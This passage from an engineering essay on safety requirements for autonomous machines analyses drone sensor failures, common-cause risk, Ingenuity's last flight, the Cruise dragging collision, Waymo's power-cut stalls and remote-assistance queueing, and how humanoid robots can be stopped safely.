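Amazon's spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, called the report misleading. She said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident, and that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. She said the drone was safer than its predecessors and that regulators had validated the design. The account of the voting rule depends on one unnamed person. However, Kudrna also said that Amazon now uses several sensor inputs so that a false lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which suggests that one previously could.

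Ingenuity's designers had dealt with the same problem without switches. Grip, Lam and colleagues, in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, explain that dust from the rotors might fool both the laser rangefinder and the camera near the ground. Outdoor tests showed no harm from dust, but they had the software ignore both sensors below about 1 m anyway. Over the last half metre, the software checks whether the helicopter is still descending as commanded. If something is blocking the descent, it treats that as the ground and stops driving the rotors. A false height could switch this check on too early, but the helicopter would still be descending freely, so the rotors would keep turning. (A strong updraught might still look like the ground.)

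Software can also reject a height that makes no sense. It predicts the height from the drone's recent motion and calculates

d = |z − ẑ| / σ

where z is the measured height, ẑ the predicted one, and σ the typical size of the difference between them. If the software expects 66 m, give or take 1 m, and the lidar reports zero, d is 66, and a filter that rejects anything above 3 would discard the reading. Delaune (2021), in *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters*, shows a filter of this type working in a test of navigation software for a future Mars helicopter. The rangefinder hit a 7 m street light, and the filter discarded the reading with no visible effect on the estimated path. This check adds no weight, but a reading that drifts slowly can pass it, and a drone that keeps rejecting its lidar soon needs another way to measure height.

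The MK30 lacked an effective requirement that one false measurement must not stop the propellers in flight. This would have been easy to write beforehand, since the MK27's voting rule already met it. If it had been written down, the engineers who removed the switches would have had to show how the drone still met the requirement without them. A second useful requirement would be to repeat the rain and dust tests in flight after every change to how the software processes lidar readings.

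### Why two sensors may be little better than one

Suppose a drone has two height sensors, each of which gives a false reading once in 1,000 flights, and the drone falls only if both do so on the same flight. If the failures are independent, meaning that one makes the other no more likely, the chance of a fall is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The failures of two lidars side by side in the rain are not independent, because the rain can cause false readings in both.

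Let p be the failure rate of each sensor and β the share of its failures that come from a common cause, such as rain, which makes both fail together. Then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Amazon says its drones now fly nearly 6,000 times a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. With p at one in 1,000 (an invented figure), a fleet of that size would have these results:

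| Share of failures with a common cause | Both sensors fail | At 6,000 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 flight in 1,000,000 | once in 5.5 months |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | once in 15 days |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | once in 1.7 days |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 3 times a day |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 6 times a day |

Even if only 1 per cent of each sensor's failures have a common cause, the pair fails eleven times as often as simple multiplication suggests. At 10 per cent, the factor c in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument for separate sensing subsystems would be about 100. Common causes also reduce the benefit of better sensors. Making each sensor ten times as reliable would improve an independent pair a hundredfold, but would improve a pair with 10 per cent common-cause failures only about tenfold.

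The average also doesn't show which flights are most dangerous. Suppose half of the failures have a common cause, and that it is always rain, which occurs on one flight in 50. Both sensors then fail on one rainy flight in 40, but on only about one dry flight in four million. Grounding the drones when it rains would help far more than adding a third lidar.

Weather is one kind of common cause. Amazon says its engineers designed out another, a single power source supplying both a component and its backup. A software update is a third, because it puts the same mistake into every sensor and drone that receives it. Two drones falling within four minutes are much more likely to have a shared cause than to be bad luck. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, describes a similar weakness in another drone, the Phoenix Wings Orca. A second pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm" when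 the drone took off. Because of a software bug, that setting cut the motors when the drone came within range of the controller. It also disabled the emergency parachute, and the drone fell from 60 m.

Amazon paused its commercial drone flights in January 2025. It attributed the pause to dust around Phoenix, which in extremely rare cases could have given a drone a false height reading, and said the December crashes were not the primary reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Amazon's changes, including some to the height sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

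Amazon has published little evidence about how well the changes work. The later accidents reported here were collisions with objects, and Amazon says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. If that means 300,000 flights without a false landing, the true rate is probably below one in 100,000, since a higher rate would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing one by now. But if only one flight in 50 was in rain, there were only 6,000 rainy flights, and the same reasoning shows only that the rate in rain is probably below one in 2,000.

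### A crane that went up after the morning check

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Here the sensors may have worked as designed, and the obstacle was new. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) gives this sequence:

- At 06:58, Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops and saw no obstruction.
- Between 07:30 and 08:00, workers raised a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the drones' base.
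- At 09:49, the crane operator felt the first drone hit.
- At 09:56, the second drone left the base.
- At 09:58, it hit the crane too.

The crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so Amazon was assuming that nothing tall would appear along its routes for about five hours at a time. The planned height was about 200 feet. The operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the drones struck it between 150 and 165 feet.

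Amazon said it was confident that there was no issue with the drones or their technology, and it added "enhanced visual landscape inspections", according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. More frequent inspections shorten the time a crane can go unnoticed but do not eliminate it. Amazon had thought of cranes, since it had put one up in a drone's flight path during testing. The NTSB's factual account does not explain why the drones' cameras failed to prevent either collision.

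The second collision is harder to excuse, because that drone set off seven minutes after the first one hit. Amazon needed a rule that when a drone disappears, no other drone enters its route until somebody knows why. Nobody would have to foresee cranes for this rule to work, and it would also cover a new mast or a faulty update. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem.

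Later drones hit thinner obstacles. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery, and in November 2026 another did the same near Detroit and ended up on a neighbour's garage. A drone that climbs back along exactly the path it came down should not hit a fixed cable, so these two probably left that path, by design or because of the wind. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a related Amazon test in February 2025, in which an employee flew another drone above an MK30 to test its emergency landing during the climb after a delivery. The flight ended in a collision. An MK30 also hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026, as SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* recounts. Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare.

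### Navigating by the texture of the ground

Ingenuity weighed 1.8 kg and was the first aircraft to fly on another planet. Mars has no satellite navigation, and radio signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer it, so the helicopter had to estimate its own motion. An inertial unit measured its acceleration and rotation, a laser rangefinder measured its height, and a camera photographed the ground 30 times a second.

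The software picked out small, high-contrast corners in one picture, such as the edges of pebbles, keeping up to 28 in each of nine parts of the image. It then looked for the same corners in the following pictures. If a pebble's direction shifts by an angle θ, in radians, during a time t, after allowing for the helicopter's own rotation, the horizontal speed is

v = hθ/t

where h is the height. One pixel of Ingenuity's camera covers 0.0036 radians, or 4.3 cm of ground from 12 m up. If a pebble moves 8 pixels in a third of a second, the helicopter is travelling at about 1 m/s. The software combined many such measurements with the inertial data and discarded corners that moved differently from the rest.

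This method assumes that the ground is roughly flat and has enough texture to track. Without texture, the software has to estimate motion from the inertial unit alone, and small errors build up. If the estimated tilt is wrong by one degree, the software counts part of Mars's gravity as sideways acceleration, and the error in estimated horizontal speed grows by 0.065 m/s every second. After eight seconds the error exceeds 0.5 m/s, the maximum horizontal speed the designers allowed at touchdown.

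Ingenuity had several sensors, but only the camera could correct its estimate of horizontal speed, so that estimate had no redundancy. The helicopter could not hover indefinitely, so it responded to any serious fault by landing at once, but landing safely also depended on knowing the horizontal speed.

### The last flight

NASA planned for Ingenuity to make five flights in 30 days, but it made 72 in almost three years. By January 2024 it had reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. SpaceNews reported that the navigation system began having trouble on Flight 70. On Flight 71 the system triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the limit, without apparent damage.

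Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was. It climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later the software could no longer find enough features, and by 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) sets out what probably happened next. The evidence for each step varies:

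| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The camera lost the features it needed | Flight data |
| The helicopter landed fast and sideways | Inferred from marks in the sand |
| The slope tipped it, and the jolt snapped all four blades | Most likely scenario, supported by the similar breaks and a structural analysis |
| Vibration tore off the rest of one blade, and the power demand cut communications | Part of the same scenario |

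NASA first thought the blades hit the ground. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said the data allow several scenarios. Fatigue over time or hidden damage from Flight 71 may have weakened the blades, and they may have broken just before touchdown. The evidence for the lack of texture is much stronger than the evidence for exactly how the rotor failed.

Engineers knew of both assumptions long before the crash. While Ingenuity was on its way to Mars, Brockers, Delaune and colleagues wrote in *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft* that it "can only fly over benign, flat and level terrain". *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) warns that Martian sand often lacks the texture visual navigation needs, and that the method sometimes fails completely there.

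The team knowingly flew Ingenuity beyond its design limits, and for a long time this worked. By December 2021, the helicopter had flown at 12 m, above its design limit of 5 m, and had covered 625 m in one flight, more than double its limit of 300 m. On Flight 9, sharp slopes caused a position error of 38 m, but the speed estimates stayed accurate. The flight was good evidence that the system could cope with slopes but gave little indication of how it would cope with bare sand.

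Ingenuity lacked an operating limit on ground texture, such as a minimum number of trackable features along the route and at the landing site. The team could have set one, and the trouble on Flight 70 would have been a good reason to. Flying again after Flight 71 was still a defensible risk because nobody was underneath and a grounded helicopter could not scout anyway, though a company that flies over houses could not make the same argument.

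The investigators recommended navigation that can handle terrain with few features. Much of the later work solves the other half of the problem, which is uneven terrain. The software in Delaune's tests divides the ground into small triangles between tracked points, so it no longer needs flat terrain, and *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes navigation for cliffs, craters and steep slopes. Both methods still need visible features to track. The 2019 rover study addresses the lack of features more directly by planning where to point a rover's mast camera, for instance towards rocks instead of sand. Ingenuity's navigation camera was fixed and pointed straight down, so a similar helicopter would have to choose a route over rocks.

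## The Cruise collision of 2023 and the San Francisco power cut of 2025: when to stop and when to move

Unlike a drone, a car in difficulty can stop where it is, but its designers still have to specify where it should stop and when it may move again. Two companies that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco chose opposite defaults. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had its cars clear the road after many kinds of collision, and in October 2023 one of them dragged an injured pedestrian along the street. Waymo's cars waited whenever they needed a person to confirm that they could cross a junction. In December 2025, so many waited at once that they blocked streets, buses and an ambulance.

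### A stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

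The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the collision in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The table also includes two earlier speeds from Koopman (2024), *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
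| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her |
| 0.23 | falling | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | rising, to at most 7.7 | The car sets off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good, 20 feet (6 m) further on |

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It braked half a second later than that. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman criticises what the car did earlier. It more than doubled its speed while she was still walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. The software also predicted crossing paths for her and the Nissan, but did not account for a possible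 collision between them.

The dragging was avoidable, whether or not the first impact was. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed hitting something and investigated before driving on. It found no failed part or software fault, so the car's second movement was a functional insufficiency.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the fallback rule. After many collisions the car pulled over out of traffic, and after others it stopped and stayed where it was. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

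After a minor collision, pulling over is usually sensible, because a car that stays in its lane may be hit from behind and blocks other traffic, including ambulances. Cruise also had reason to clear the road quickly because the press and public had criticised it heavily when its cars got stranded in traffic earlier. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design.

The software treated anything it hit that was not a motor vehicle as a person, so its failure to classify the pedestrian made no difference at this stage. Its response depended on the location of the impact. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the software registered a side collision, which led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the lane at the edge of the road and stops there.

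The software located the impact by checking where it had been tracking objects just beforehand. By then the pedestrian was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

The second error was in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no lane left to pull into. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Either a correct impact location or a correct map would apparently have kept the car still.

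In Jackson's terms, the rule depended on the assumption that an object's tracked position just before an impact shows where it is afterwards. That assumption is least likely to hold for someone lying on the ground, who is also most likely to end up under the car.

The software had other evidence that it did not use. It had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away and had lost track of her. The anti-lock brakes had reacted as the wheel went over her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Then a front wheel spun because her body was holding the car back.

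A monitor meant to detect mechanical faults finally stopped the car. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a sign that the car was no longer driving properly. Without the monitor, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet (30 m).

Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. In the Cruise collision the wait would have been short, because Cruise's agents in Arizona were connected within five seconds, but the car had already set off. One agent later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for half a minute, the car should wait unless it is more than 99.99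 per cent sure that nobody is underneath.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October, but did not explain how the new software makes that decision. The company did not initially point out the dragging to several regulators, and California's DMV suspended its driverless permit on 24 October.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5 and 40 per cent. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the end of 2025, and the same flaw would be expected to cause between one and ten such collisions over that distance. A large fleet will eventually encounter faults that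 are too rare to find easily by testing.

### Dark traffic lights and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally request confirmation from remote assistance before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

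The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. But the checks produced a surge of requests for remote assistance, and each car that had sent one waited for an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve round them. The problem with remote assistance here was delay, rather than a wrong answer as in Austin.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars, asked for details. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo claimed that the number of stalled cars was confidential, but Waymo (2026) gave figures three weeks later:

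- Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time.
- They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not go on without outside help.
- In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest.
- The first lights failed at about noon, but requests did not far exceed their usual volume until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

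Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

The city's records show that the stopped cars held up emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the power cut began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

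Waymo and the city differ on how often emergency crews had to move the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two instances. The city documented at least four and thinks busy staff left others unrecorded, so neither count is reliable.

### How one event can overwhelm remote assistance

A well-staffed service can collapse. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and six remote agents, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request (these numbers are invented). Together, the agents can answer 720 requests an hour.

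On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every four hours, perhaps because of a double-parked lorry or a confusing lane marking, so the fleet sends 200 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, standard queueing theory gives a chance of less than 1 per cent that a car has to wait, and those that do wait about seven seconds on average. Six agents may therefore seem more than the company needs.

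Now the traffic lights fail. Each car meets 12 dark lights an hour and asks for confirmation at a quarter of them, so it sends three requests for every hour it spends driving. The fleet begins to send 2,400 requests an hour, more than three times as many as the agents can answer. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars that are still moving send only as many as the agents can handle:

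3 × (cars still moving) = 720

That leaves 240 cars moving and 560 waiting. Since the agents answer 720 requests an hour, each car waits 560/720 of an hour, or about 47 minutes. The queue reaches about 220 cars after ten minutes and more than 500 after an hour.

The agents work as fast as before, and every car does what its designers intended. But the requests now have a common cause, just as rain can make two height sensors on the same drone fail.

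Growth makes this problem harder to notice. If the company doubles both its cars and its agents, waits on ordinary days become even rarer, because a larger team copes better with random variation. But a power cut then leaves 1,120 cars waiting instead of 560.

The company could hire more agents, but it would need more than 20 to keep up, and on an ordinary day they would be busy less than a tenth of the time. It could also reduce the number of requests. If each car sent a request at only one in 20 dark traffic lights, the fleet would send 480 requests an hour, and the original six agents could answer each one after a wait of a few seconds.

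Waymo has mainly tried to reduce how often its cars need remote assistance. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context so that they request help less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it could also provide more remote assistance, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, objected to relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency.

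These measures should help in a similar power cut. But the mark is itself a common cause, since one wrong entry would affect every car in the area. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a disaster cut off wireless communications too, the cars would get no answers however many agents were on duty. Smith noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others, so agents may have to free them in a particular order. The example above leaves out this constraint, which would make the delays worse.

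### Requirements for a whole fleet

The 1,593 long stops all came in one afternoon and evening, and they delayed emergency crews. If they had been spread evenly over a year, there would have been four or five a day across the city, and few people would have noticed. A limit on how often a single car may stall would apply equally to both cases, because each car's record could be the same in both.

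Some requirements therefore have to refer to the fleet. They might limit how many cars may be stationary in traffic in one district at once, or how long the company may take to clear a street for a fire engine, however many cars are involved. In Jackson's scheme, the machine that has to meet such a requirement consists of the cars, the dispatch software, the remote agents and the hotline. The cars' designers had assumed that an agent would answer promptly. Van Lamsweerde would call this assumption an expectation, and the whole company had to make it true.

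A matching specification might require the dispatch software to stop sending cars into the area and tell those still moving to park when more than 20 requests are waiting. Engineers could test this by sending hundreds of simulated requests at once. The timing of these steps matters. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, and by then the queue in the example above is close to its maximum. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, which suggests that taking cars off the road is much slower than refusing new passengers.

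San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Its transport agency reports that in June 2025, before the power cut, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. An overloaded hotline was therefore foreseeable.

California's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The DMV had begun consulting on the rules in April 2025, well before the power cut, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records. The main provisions appear in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

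- Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised, and their remote staff must meet new standards.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive.

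Several of these requirements apply to a fleet or a company. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone. The two-minute rule may be less effective than it seems, because even if a company sends the order in time, a car that is waiting for an agent or stuck behind another stalled car may be unable to obey it.

SB 1246, a bill before the California Legislature, instead proposed limiting the result, by requiring companies to move an obstructing car within five minutes of detecting the obstruction, or within 30 minutes if they needed field staff or a tow truck. The California Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the current proceeding needed to address. The proposed text of the commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published in September, covers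 matters such as permits and airports but not planning for power cuts, though the proceeding remains open.

### Choosing a fallback to suit the situation

Each company's default would have worked better in the other's emergency. Cruise's car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for an answer, as Waymo's cars did. The ambulance might have got through if Waymo's cars had cleared the road without waiting.

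The cases differ in how much harm a car can do by moving and how quickly the harm of waiting builds up. After a collision, someone may be touching the car or lying under it, so moving even a metre could injure them severely, while waiting a few seconds does little harm. At a dark traffic light, nobody has been hurt and the rules for crossing are well known, but the harm from waiting grows with every minute and every extra car. A specification could forbid movement after a collision until the car or an agent has accounted for everyone nearby, and in other cases set a time limit after which the car must leave the traffic lane by itself.

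A car may also have a collision during a power cut, when agents already have hundreds of requests about traffic lights to answer. The system must move reports of collisions to the front of the queue so that the car does not have to wait behind those requests.

Existing definitions give designers little help with such choices. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A two-legged robot, unlike a car, may fall over when it stops. Koopman notes that the risk remaining in a minimal risk condition need not be minimal. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum level of safety. Smith argues that if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs in SAE's level 3, which relies on a person as a fallback, instead of level 4,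 which does not.

Cruise ranked its fallbacks for faults mainly by how well the car could still drive. With a trivial fault, the car finished its shift. As faults became more serious, it returned to base after the current trip, pulled over, slowed to a stop away from junctions, or stopped quickly in its lane. This ranking makes sense for broken parts, and it cut the dragging short once the wheel readings no longer matched. But it could not have kept Cruise's car from setting off after the collision or helped Waymo's cars at the dark lights, because all of them could still drive but lacked information about their surroundings.

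Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) that a manoeuvre chosen without examining the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, and they judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

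They also consider a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator for help. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system may be unable to bring it to a suitable stop because it is outside the conditions it was designed for. A car with a working connection can end up in a similar position if the queue for remote help is overloaded.

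Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing such driving only where the vehicle can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. Under this rule, a car in the power cut would enter a dark junction only if it could cross without an agent's answer. Otherwise it would have to pull over before the junction, while it still had space to do so.

This is a better rule than waiting in the junction, but it may exclude streets with no free space at the kerb. It also applies to each vehicle separately. Once one car has stopped in a parking space, the 20 cars behind it can't use it, so the dispatch software would have to reserve spaces and keep cars out of the area when none were left.

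## Humanoid robots: stopping a machine that can fall, and writing rules for open-ended tasks

Unlike a car, a two-legged humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so switching it off can make it fall over. This is a problem because factories usually switch a machine off when they need to make it safe quickly.

### What an emergency stop does

An emergency stop is typically a red button that anyone nearby can press. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls it a complementary protective measure, because it does not keep people away from a hazard and can only limit the harm once somebody has noticed the problem. Two electrical standards, IEC 60204-1 and the American NFPA 79, distinguish three ways of stopping:

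- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest by itself.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt and then removes the power.
- Category 2 uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

According to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a category 1 stop in one ABB robot controller brakes the arm with its motors and cuts the power after about a second. The sensor maker wenglor says in *Stop Category* that engineers may use categories 0 and 1 to stop a machine when there is danger, but may use category 2 only to change the operating mode. This is presumably because a machine with live motors can start moving again if its controls fail.

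Both permitted categories end with the power off, so they rely on the domain assumption that a machine without power is harmless. Hardly anyone would think to write this assumption down. It is true of a welding arm with brakes on its joints, but not of a robot that needs its motors to balance.

Take a robot 1.7 m tall that weighs 70 kg, and suppose its joints lock when the power goes off, so that it topples like a plank. If its weight is spread evenly over its height L, its head hits the ground at

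v = √(3gL)

which is 7.1 m/s (25 km/h). Starting from a lean of 2 degrees, the robot lands after about a second and a half, and it can hit anyone within 1.7 m. The fall releases about 580 joules, as much as a 10 kg dumbbell dropped from 6 m. If the joints go limp instead, the robot crumples and lands nearer its feet, but it is harder to predict which way it will go.

A category 2 stop would keep the robot standing, but engineers are not allowed to use one in an emergency. A category 1 stop could work if the robot uses its last few seconds of power to get into a posture it can hold unpowered. However, a slower stop is worse for someone whose hand the robot is squeezing against a shelf, because that force needs to be released at once. Designers could cut power to the arms immediately and keep the legs powered until the robot is down. But limp arms may drop whatever they are carrying, and the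 sudden change of weight would disturb the robot's balance just as it starts to lower itself.

### A standard for robots that balance

ISO (2025) revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, in February 2025. It covers safe design, risk reduction, and the information a maker must supply. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and a second part covers how a factory integrates the robot into a workplace. ISO 10218-1 does not apply where the public has access.

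Neither part covers the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a proposal for a new standard that BSI, Britain's standards body, has published. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories. The copy of the proposal from MTA, a British manufacturing association, adds that companies are already using these robots.

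The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO defines its subject as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms. Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, explained in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the definition avoids the word "humanoid" because the industry cannot easily agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the text and aim to publish it around May 2028.

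The ISO standard is at the committee draft stage, so its requirements can still change. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, is to follow. That part matters a great deal for a machine that can fall, because the integrator decides how smooth the floor is, what the robot carries and how close people work to it. The standard does not cover homes, shops or hospitals.

Companies are moving ahead with humanoids before the standards due in 2028. In June 2026 China began an initiative to be able to deploy humanoids at the 10,000-unit scale by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The industry ministry's draft plan for those standards also has a target date of 2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found a similar lag in research,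 most of which was on physical safety and much less on standards.

### Kneel, sit, hold still or step away

Until a standard settles the matter, designers have to choose for themselves where a balancing robot should come to rest. Each option depends on different assumptions:

| Safe state | Floor | Load | People nearby | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneel | Firm, fairly level, with room for the knees | Does not tip the robot forward as it goes down | Nobody is at its feet or under the load | The legs work for a few more seconds |
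| Sit | A strong seat behind it, or room to reach the ground | Does not pull it off balance on the way down | Nobody is behind it | The legs work for a few more seconds |
| Hold still | Not slippery or moving | The arms can hold it until help comes | Nobody bumps into the robot | Legs, balance sensors, computer and battery all keep working |
| Step away | Clear for several steps | Does not swing or block the robot's view | The robot knows where everyone is | Everything needed for walking works |

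Once a robot is kneeling or sitting, its power can be turned off. But getting down is risky, especially with a load. If the 70 kg robot holds a 15 kg box 40 cm in front of it, their combined centre of mass is 7 cm further forward than the robot's own. If its feet reach only 12 cm ahead of its normal balance point, the load uses up more than half of that margin before the robot bends its knees.

Holding still looks like the simplest option, but it asks most of the hardware over time. With category 0, the safety function can be little more than a relay that opens. Here it is the whole balancing system, for as long as the stop lasts. The robot may not even stay still. When something pushes it, it can recover without taking a step only if its body moves slower than

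v = d√(g/h)

where h is the height of its centre of mass and d the distance from there to the edge of its feet, measured along the floor. With h = 0.9 m and d = 10 cm, the limit is 0.33 m/s. A worker who backs into the robot could easily exceed that, and the robot would then have to step or fall.

Kneeling and then cutting the power is probably the best default, since it amounts to a slow category 1 stop. If someone is lying at the robot's feet, holding still is safer until they are clear. Stepping away makes sense when the robot is blocking something, such as a fire exit, but it requires the most knowledge of the surroundings, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre did. If a leg motor has failed, none of the four may be possible, and the best the robot can do is fall where nobody is standing.

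All of this is easier if people are far away. Companies have used cages to keep people apart from humanoids, but *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the robots are starting to leave them. Sensors can partly replace the cages. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks, halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026). But the company warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this kind of detection is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

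The choice of safe state determines how much space such a system needs. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect them and 3 seconds to kneel. If the robot can hit anyone within 1.7 m by falling, it has to detect the person 6.8 m away to finish kneeling in time. If it only stops work and stands still, which takes half a second, 2.8 m is enough, but it could still fall on the person if they keep walking towards it. With a 6.8 m zone, a robot in a busy warehouse would spend much of the day kneeling.

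### Rules for tasks that nobody listed

A general-purpose humanoid takes instructions in ordinary language, unlike a welding arm. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the humanoid Apollo 2 carrying out a request to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. Nobody can list in advance all such requests, or all the objects that will be around the robot.

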